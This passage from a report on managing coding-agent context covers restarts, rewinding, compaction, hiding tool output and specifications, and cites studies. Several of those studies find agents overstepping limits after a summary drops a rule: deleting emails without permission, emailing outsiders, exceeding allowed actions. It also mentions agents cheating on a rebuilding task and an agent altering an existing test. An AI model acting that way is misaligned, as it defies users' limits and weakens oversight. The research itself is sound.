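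The 16-call limit was based on Luna's results, so DeepSeek's loss shows that a limit that suits one model can make another perform much worse, not that restarts are harmful in general. Luna's small gain disappeared over all 19 issues, of which it solved 68.21% with the limit and 68.42% without it. Anthropic's limit of two corrections could have the same weakness, since nothing suggests that one number suits every model and task.

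### Restarts that keep earlier edits

A clean restart discards good work along with bad. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to monitor a coding agent and stop runs that looked likely to fail. The agent then started over with an empty conversation and the original files, but it could inspect and reapply the edits from the stopped run.

They compared this with a clean restart and with an existing method in which another model, Claude Sonnet 4, sends the agent feedback on its mistakes while it works. The table shows the share of issues solved at the alarm setting that stopped the most runs.

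| Agent's model | Left alone | Feedback during the run | Clean restart | Restart with earlier edits on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 52.4% | 49.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 63.4% | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.0% | 63.6% | 65.2% |

This study comes closest to directly comparing correcting a coding agent with restarting it. Feedback raised the weakest model's success rate by 4.2 points and lowered the strongest model's by 3.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that feedback disrupts a capable agent's reasoning. However, the feedback came from a model, not from a person who might know an unstated requirement.

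Offering the agent the earlier edits worked better than a clean restart for all three models. For Qwen3.6-27B, most of the difference came from runs that the alarm had stopped by mistake. Of those, 27.5% failed after a clean restart, compared with 8.8% when the edits were available. Some of the advantage may come from extra work, because offering the edits used 43.8% more tokens than leaving the agent alone, while a clean restart used 18.2% more. The test set was also small, with 100 issues that each model attempted five times.

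Clean restarts did no harm here, unlike in the recombined runs, probably because each new attempt had a full budget.

The agent's option to reject the old edits may matter. Jain and Vedam tested a context reset that kept earlier edits automatically. When Luna made three invalid tool calls in a row, the harness cleared the conversation but left the edited files in place. It then gave the model the original issue and a short summary of which files had changed. On four hard issues, Luna succeeded in none of 20 attempts with these resets and one of 20 without them.

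The resets changed how the attempts failed. Without resets, 18 of 20 attempts ended in repeated invalid calls, while all 20 attempts with resets ran out of calls. The average cost was 56.7% higher with resets. Wrong edits left in the files may have held the agent back, but Luna had succeeded in only one of 20 earlier attempts at these issues with the same limit on calls, so even a return to its earlier performance would have produced few successes. This experiment is the closest of these to using /clear in Claude Code, except that the new conversation began with the old prompt instead of a better one.

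### Asking a model to ignore earlier messages

Typing "ignore everything I said before" is easier than starting again, and *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested whether it works as well. The "reset" in the title is an instruction like this one, which leaves the earlier messages in the context.

The study used seven open models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. A simulated user argued more and more insistently for a wrong answer, and the study then tested several ways to undo the effect. Each of the 14 combinations of model and question set counted as recovered only if its average behaviour returned almost exactly to what it was without the pressure.

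| What followed the pressure | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore it | 2 of 14 |
| The user admits the claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| A system message warns about it | 2 of 14 |
| The model has to check its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaces the history | 11 of 14 |
| A factual restatement of the task replaces the history | 12 of 14 |
| The harness deletes the history | 14 of 14 |

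After the request to ignore the pressure, its remaining effect ranged from large to slight. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B still gave the wrong answer an average probability of 73%, compared with 9% without pressure. On the other set, Qwen2.5-14B gave the wrong answer an average probability of 11%, compared with 8% without pressure.

Deletion was almost certain to work, because it recreates the pressure-free conversation used as the baseline. The history also contained the model's own wrong answers, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from the user. The setup is more like a user insisting on a wrong diagnosis of a bug than a user correcting an agent's mistake. Still, the results are good evidence that asking a small model to disregard a message is a poor substitute for removing it.

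Adding reliable evidence worked much better than asking the model to forget. With the full history kept, a block of trusted facts raised average accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9%. Shnaidman built these facts from the benchmark's answers, so this is a best case. By analogy, giving an agent a sample file that opens correctly in the user's spreadsheet program may help more than telling it to forget about commas.

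### Rewinding

Rewinding removes a failed attempt but keeps the useful work before it. In Claude Code, every message from the user creates a checkpoint. Pressing Escape twice or running /rewind opens a menu for restoring the conversation, the files or both. The user can then send a better version of the message that went wrong.

In the CSV session, the user could have rewound both the conversation and the files to just before "Use JSON instead" and asked for semicolons. The agent would still have had the source files and its first exporter in context, but nothing about JSON. But the existing test would still have been wrong, because the agent had changed it while writing that first exporter. To fix that, the user would have had to rewind to the start or ask the agent to restore the original test.

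How far back the user rewinds may matter. Shnaidman removed the user's pressure in stages for five combinations that it had strongly affected. With the full history, the wrong answer's probability averaged 46 points higher than with no pressure. Removing the most insistent message reduced the gap to 41 points, and also removing the next most insistent reduced it to 28. The gap fell to about zero only when all the pressure was removed. If failed corrections work the same way, a user should rewind to before the first one, because rewinding past only the latest would do little.

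Anthropic warns that checkpoints cover only changes that Claude makes with its file-editing tools. If Claude changed a file by running a shell command, rewinding does not undo the change, and Claude may have no record of making it. A version-control system such as Git is safer for restoring a whole project.

Nobody seems to have measured how well rewinding works when a user decides to do it. Wang, Lyu and colleagues tried an existing method that returns coding agents to an earlier step. In preliminary tests it slightly lowered the success rate, and they think this was because it disrupted runs that would have succeeded. A user who rewinds after seeing a definite mistake is less likely to disrupt such a run. It's also worth changing the message before resending it, since one very small model in Gumaan's tests mostly repeated its failed calls after the harness deleted them.

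### Errors that agents fix themselves

Sometimes it is best to wait. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs without help. They found 1,403 errors, and the agents fixed 725 of them. In one run, an agent looking up a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the problem at the next step and had returned to the airline's site three steps later.

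Agents fixed 54.8% of their errors in a set of browser and desktop tasks, and 32.8% in a second set that used only websites. A fix typically took two steps in the first set and three in the second, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. The rate also varied by model. In the first set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 45.6% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.9%.

Tang and colleagues credited the agent with 2.99% of visible resolutions in coding sessions, far below these rates, but their dataset covered only problems that a developer had objected to.

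The typical recovery times can mislead a user deciding how long to wait. They cover only errors that agents eventually fixed, so they don't show how likely an error is to go away if it's still present after three steps. Duan and colleagues also never intervened in a run, so they can't say whether intervening would have helped.

Waiting makes most sense when the agent can detect the problem itself. If the JSON exporter crashes on dates, the error message is already in the context, and the agent may well fix the crash before the user finishes typing. But if the exporter uses commas where the user needs semicolons, every test may pass, and the agent has no reason to change anything. The user should step in at once in that case, or when the agent is about to do something hard to undo, such as deleting data.

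### Signs that another correction will fail

Another correction is more likely to help when it gives the agent information it lacks. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), four models attempted 32 programming problems that models often failed. After a failed attempt, they received error messages and details of the failed tests. All four solved considerably more problems than with a single attempt, and DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini improved steadily over the attempts. But the models got extra attempts as well as feedback, so the study doesn't show how much the feedback contributed.

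How the agent responds to the first correction may be a better guide than the number of corrections. *Seq@K* (2026) gave models feedback on failed answers and let them try again. In coding, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts were identical to the previous one, as were 6% of DeepSeek V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same code. Across the benchmarks, unhelpful revisions almost never led to success on the next attempt. If an agent returns the same code after a clear correction, there is little reason to wait for a second failure before starting over.

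*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly advises restarting when new corrections no longer change how the agent interprets the task. It recommends beginning the new session with a single specification that contains the settled requirements and any open questions. For the CSV project, the settled requirements are semicolons between values and no changes to the existing tests. The open question is whether the agent may delete the test it wrote for JSON.

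Starting a new conversation won't help when the old one isn't the cause of the problem. In Tang and colleagues' data, for example, malformed commands recurred across sessions. In such a case, the new prompt has to include which commands the user's shell rejects.

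## Summarising, pruning and rewriting the context

Clearing a conversation also discards whatever was useful in it. Other methods keep the task going and change what the model reads. The harness can summarise the history or hide parts of it. The user can keep the requirements in a file, restate them, or send side work to a separate context.

### Compaction

In the usual procedure, described in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the harness prompts the model to summarise its work when the context reaches a threshold, typically 90% to 95% of the window. It then starts a fresh context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. In an example from Anthropic's *Context editing*, summarising shrinks a conversation from about 100,000 tokens to 2,000 or 3,000. The summary covers all user messages, agent replies,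 tool calls, tool results and earlier summaries, according to *Context engineering* by Anthropic's Isabella He (2026).

A good summary could undo several kinds of harm because it shortens the context, leaves out instructions that no longer apply, and can describe a failed attempt without reproducing it. But the model writing the summary must first work out which instructions are current. If it gets this wrong, the faulty summary may become the only record of what the user asked for.

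According to Anthropic, Claude Code users can influence the summary by adding instructions to the /compact command, such as what to focus on, or by putting standing instructions in CLAUDE.md. They can also pick a message and summarise only what came before it or only what came after. Summarising what came after lets a user condense a run of failed attempts but keep the earlier work in full.

### Compaction and task performance

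Salle and colleagues tested compaction on long tasks, such as reproducing the results of research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did about equally well at every threshold, although GPT-5.4 compacted 15 times per run on average at the lowest one. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

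None of the four alternatives tested beat an ordinary summary by the agent's own model. Having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries made little difference to Opus but lowered GPT-5.4's score on the papers from 0.59 to 0.43. Saving the full history to a file for the agent to consult later didn't help either. These tests were small, with three papers and two runs per paper in each setting.

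Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks make compaction look safer than it is. In these benchmarks, the goal never changes and no user intervenes. The agent's progress is saved in its files, so it can recover most of what a summary omits by rereading them. But a user's corrections often exist only in the conversation, so the agent can't recover them from files.

### Which instructions summaries lose

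Salle and colleagues examined what happens to those corrections in 44 real sessions from SWE-chat. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that were still in force when the harness compacted the conversation, then checked whether each one appeared in the next summary. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints overall. They lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could do or change, such as "Don't touch the existing tests".

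Repeated compaction made the losses worse. In the program-rebuilding task, the opening message contained three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist. Models varied widely, from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so these runs don't show that the missing rules caused the cheating.

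*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much heavier losses. The researchers inserted constraints into long conversations, and the compaction methods they tested kept only 17% of them on average. Their test was harder because most of the models writing the summaries were small or open, many of the conversations were stitched together from separate ones, and the constraint normally appeared just once, at the start. It also left out requirements about what to build, which summaries tend to keep. The 81% from SWE-chat is probably a better guide to coding sessions, though it comes from only 44 of them.

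In one set of conversations, retention also depended on length. It reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the conversations grew towards 100,000. Compacting earlier might therefore preserve more rules each time, but a long session would then need more compactions, each of which could lose some rules.

### What agents do after a rule disappears

Wang and colleagues also tested the consequences. They told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. No agent deleted anything before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the rule was missing from the summary.

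Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar pattern in seven models. Each agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later a request that would break it. No agent broke the rule while the original conversation was in context, but 30% did after compaction. In five of the models, Chen also checked the summaries, including some from runs in which text had been planted to crowd out or remove the rule. Agents broke the rule in 38% of cases where the summary had lost it and in none where the summary had kept it.

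The summaries in Chen's main experiment were deliberately short. When Chen lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A harness that allows a few thousand tokens should do better.

Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness preserved, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user message. This is a reason to put lasting rules somewhere the harness reloads or preserves, and not only in a mid-task message.

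In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled what the summaries contained. When the summaries kept the limits on what the agent was allowed to do, none of the agents exceeded them. When the summaries left the limits out, 87% did. The researchers chose what to omit, so the experiment shows how much an omission can matter but doesn't measure how often summaries omit limits in practice.

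### Keeping requirements outside the summary

The simplest protection is to put the rules back after each compaction. Chen did this automatically, using about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero. In the inbox test, restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions only from 30 to 13. One possible reason is that the summary still conflicted with the rule. In a published example, the task was to suggest deletions, but the summary described it as deleting promotional emails and spam. A request to continue also accompanied the restated rule, and an agent could take that request as the permission it was waiting for.

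To avoid relying on the user's memory, Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message and copy any constraint into a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list captured 90.3% to 95.1% of the constraints, depending on the type of conversation. In a multiple-choice test of what the model would do next, the model chose the action that respected the constraint about 54% of the time with the summary alone and 93% to 96% with the list.

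A heavily corrected session would be a harder test for the method, because it adds constraints to the list as it finds them. After several changes of plan, the list could contain both "use JSON" and "use CSV". The method would also need to drop or replace entries when the user changes the request.

The same restatement can help even before the context has been compacted, as it did in the experiments that repeated the task just before the final question. It also leaves the cached history intact.

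### Choosing when to compact

A token threshold triggers a summary regardless of what the agent is doing. In an example from *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a scheduled summary erased facts that a search agent had already verified, and the agent then guessed the wrong mushroom.

Li and colleagues also counted how summaries changed a small model's answers to competition mathematics problems. Summaries at fixed intervals changed 1,486 wrong answers to right ones and 1,009 right answers to wrong ones. The researchers then let the model decide at regular points whether to summarise, using a short list of conditions. It was told to summarise after finishing part of the problem and to wait if it was stuck or in the middle of a derivation. Accuracy rose from 41.4% with fixed intervals to 45.5%, with a similar number of tokens. Giving models a summary tool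 without the conditions had uneven results, because some used it at bad moments and others hardly used it.

Models can be trained to decide when to compact their context. In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model in two stages. In the first, a stronger model corrected the coding model's decisions about when to compact, its summaries and its next actions, and the coding model learned from the corrected runs. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded it only for solving the task. Its success rate on real software issues rose from 30.4% to 39.6%, even though the full history always fitted in the context window.

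Most of that gain probably came from the training in general. When the harness ignored the trained model's requests to compact, the model's success rate fell by 19.9 points with a budget of $0.10 per task but by only 1.9 points with $4.00. Even the smaller drop may overstate the benefit of compacting, since the model had learned to work with summaries and then had to do without them.

Compaction also affects cost through the prompt cache. Suppose that reading a cached token costs a tenth as much as processing a new one. The next step is then cheaper after compaction only if:

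length of the summary < length of the history it replaces / 10

Li and colleagues give the same break-even point, and their search summaries were 20 to 80 times shorter than the history. In the CSV session, about 41,000 tokens had accumulated on top of the initial 12,000 when the user asked for semicolons, so the break-even point for a summary was about 4,100 tokens. This excludes the cost of writing the summary and of rereading any files the agent needs again.

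### Hiding old tool output

A harness can also shorten the context by replacing old tool results with a short placeholder. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with summarising on 500 software issues. In the coding agent tested, tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average step. One version hid all tool output more than ten steps old. The other summarised 21 steps at a time and kept the latest ten in full. The table shows the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

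| Model | Full history | Old output hidden | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

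Hiding output did about as well as summarising, and both usually cut costs by around half. Only Gemini with thinking turned on solved significantly fewer issues with either method than with its full history.

Summaries also tended to make runs longer. Qwen3-Coder took 15% more steps with summaries than with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the total cost, partly because these calls could reuse little cached text.

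Combining the two methods worked best in a smaller test of 50 issues. The agent hid old output first and summarised only after 43 steps, which cost 7% less than hiding alone and 11% less than summarising alone. But the settings need tuning. In OpenHands, another harness, hiding everything older than ten steps sharply reduced performance, and hiding matched summarising only when the limit was changed to 58 steps.

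Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports the company's own results from September 2025. Clearing old tool results improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29%, and by 39% when the agent could also save notes to files. In a separate test with 100 rounds of web searching, clearing reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish work that would otherwise have overrun the context window. The announcement doesn't give the scores behind these percentages. Search tasks also favour the method, because search agents collect a lot of text they never need again.

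By default, Anthropic's version starts clearing old tool results at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent. Clearing a result invalidates the cache from that point on, so developers can set a minimum amount to clear each time. If the agent needs a cleared file, it can read it again. Output that it can't reproduce, such as the response of a website that has since changed, is riskier to remove.

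In a session full of corrections, this method's main weakness is that it keeps the user's messages, including those that no longer apply. By default it also keeps the agent's own tool calls, and when an agent writes code through a tool, the call contains that code. In the CSV session, clearing would remove the error from the crashed JSON exporter but could leave the exporter's faulty code. In Gumaan's tests on very small models, copying came mainly from the failed call, not from the error. Anthropic offers a setting that also clears the calls, but deleting failed calls had mixed results in the experiments on failed attempts.

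### A specification edited in place

The user can also record a correction in a document. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends keeping decisions in a specification that the agent loads at the start of each session, so that the team settles each point once instead of raising it in every review. When the user changes the format from JSON to CSV, the new line replaces the old one, and the next session starts without the request for JSON.

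Editing the file helps less within the same session. If the agent has already read the file, the old version is still in its context as a tool result, along with the code it wrote to match. Editing therefore works best with a context reset or compaction. If the harness keeps the specification near the start of the context, reloading it after each edit also loses most of the prompt cache.

How the file is edited matters, especially if a model edits it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote its accumulated notes in full after each task. After 60 tasks, the notes had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes.

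Their remedy is to store the notes as separate numbered items. A model proposes adding or changing particular items, and an ordinary program merges the changes, so an update to one item can't erase the rest. This improved results on agent tasks by an average of 10.6% over the methods they compared it with. The notes contained lessons from many tasks, not one user's requirements, and the collapse is a single example. But the same precaution makes sense for a specification, where changing the line about the format should leave the line about tests intact.

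Anthropic recommends that a specification name the files involved, state what is out of scope, and end with a check that the finished feature works. A specification can also be written as tests. A test that fails unless the exported file has semicolons is more precise than a sentence describing the requirement, and the agent can run it after every change.

### Subagents and side questions

The methods so far deal with text already in the context, while a subagent can keep text out of the main context in the first place. The main agent gives the subagent a task, the subagent does it in its own context, and only its report comes back. In the CSV session, a subagent could have fixed the crash on dates and reported that dates need converting to text. The crashed exporter and its error output would never have entered the main conversation.

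With Claude Code's /btw command, a user can ask a quick question without adding the answer to the conversation history. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with growing contexts, describes a related technique called programmatic tool calling. The model writes a short program that calls several tools and returns only the final result, so the intermediate output stays out of the context.

Isolation, like compaction, can lose information. The main agent has to describe the work to the subagent, and if it leaves out the rule about existing tests, the subagent may not know about it. The subagent's report is also a summary and can omit something that turns out to matter. Salle and colleagues leave a comparison between subagents and compaction to future work.

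### Batching corrections

Harnesses that hold the user's messages until a step or turn ends can also reduce the number of corrections that reach the model. If the user or another model merges the waiting messages into one, the agent never receives an instruction that a later message has replaced. If the user of the CSV program had asked for JSON and then changed their mind while the agent was still writing the first exporter, a merged message would have contained only "use semicolons", and the agent would have avoided the 14,000 tokens of JSON work.

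Two earlier results support this indirectly. Models did far better when Laban and colleagues gave them a whole request in one message, and when Liu and colleagues' mediator merged a conversation into a single request. Both studies tested models on short problems, not on work with files while messages waited in a queue.

The agent may continue in the wrong direction while a correction waits, an effect those experiments didn't measure. Small changes can wait, but GitHub's advice to deliver a correction at once when the agent is doing the wrong thing still holds. Merging, like summarising, can also drop a rule that still applies.

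### The methods compared

The table compares what each method does to the conversation. The costs assume prompt caching.

| Method | What it removes | What it may lose | Cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | Most or all of the history | Rules about how to work and what to leave alone; exact details | A call to write the summary; the cache for the replaced text; rereading files | Length, and also old instructions and failed attempts if the summary is good |
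| Hiding old tool output | Results of earlier tool calls | Output the agent can't get again | The cache after the first hidden result; repeated tool calls | Length |
| Deleting failed calls | The call and its error | The reason it failed | The cache after the deleted call; possible repetition | Copying of failed attempts |
| Specification edited in place | The old line in the file, but not copies already in the context | Other requirements, if a model rewrites the whole file | The user's time; some of the cache if the harness reloads the file | Old and conflicting instructions |
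| Restating requirements | Nothing | Any requirement missing from the restatement may seem to have lapsed | A few tokens; the cache survives | Neglected or outdated instructions |
| Subagents and side questions | Nothing, but they keep new material out | Rules missing from the handover; details missing from the report | Tokens for the second context; the main cache survives | Length and failed attempts |
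| Batching corrections | Replaced instructions that haven't yet reached the model, if merged | Rules dropped in merging | Delay, and work done in the meantime; the cache survives | Old and conflicting instructions |

### Rewriting the CSV session

When the user of the CSV program asks for semicolons, the conversation already contains the comma-separated exporter, two JSON exporters, the error from the first JSON exporter, the rule against changing existing tests, and several changes to the tests.

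At 53,000 tokens, the session is well below the point where compaction normally starts, but the user could run /compact. A poor summary might read:

> The user wants to export data from the program. The agent wrote a CSV exporter and then a JSON exporter, which crashed at first but now works. The tests cover the JSON export and all pass. The next step is to switch the export to CSV with semicolons and get all the tests passing again.

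This summary covers the goal, the progress and the next step, so the agent could carry on without noticing a gap. But it omits the rule about existing tests, and its last sentence gives the agent a reason to break that rule. When the JSON test starts to fail, the agent won't be able to tell from the summary which tests it may change. The summary also mentions the crash but not its cause.

A better version settles the open question about the JSON test and leaves out the history of the format:

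> The agent must now export the data as CSV with semicolons between values, leave the existing tests unchanged, delete the JSON test it added, and write a test for the CSV export. The program currently exports JSON, and the existing tests are back in their original form. An earlier exporter crashed because it did not convert dates to text.

A model could draft this, but the user should check the draft, because only the user knows whether the rule about tests still holds and whether the JSON test can be deleted. The user can then send it in the existing conversation, which keeps the cache but leaves both JSON exporters in the context, or run /clear and paste it into a new one.
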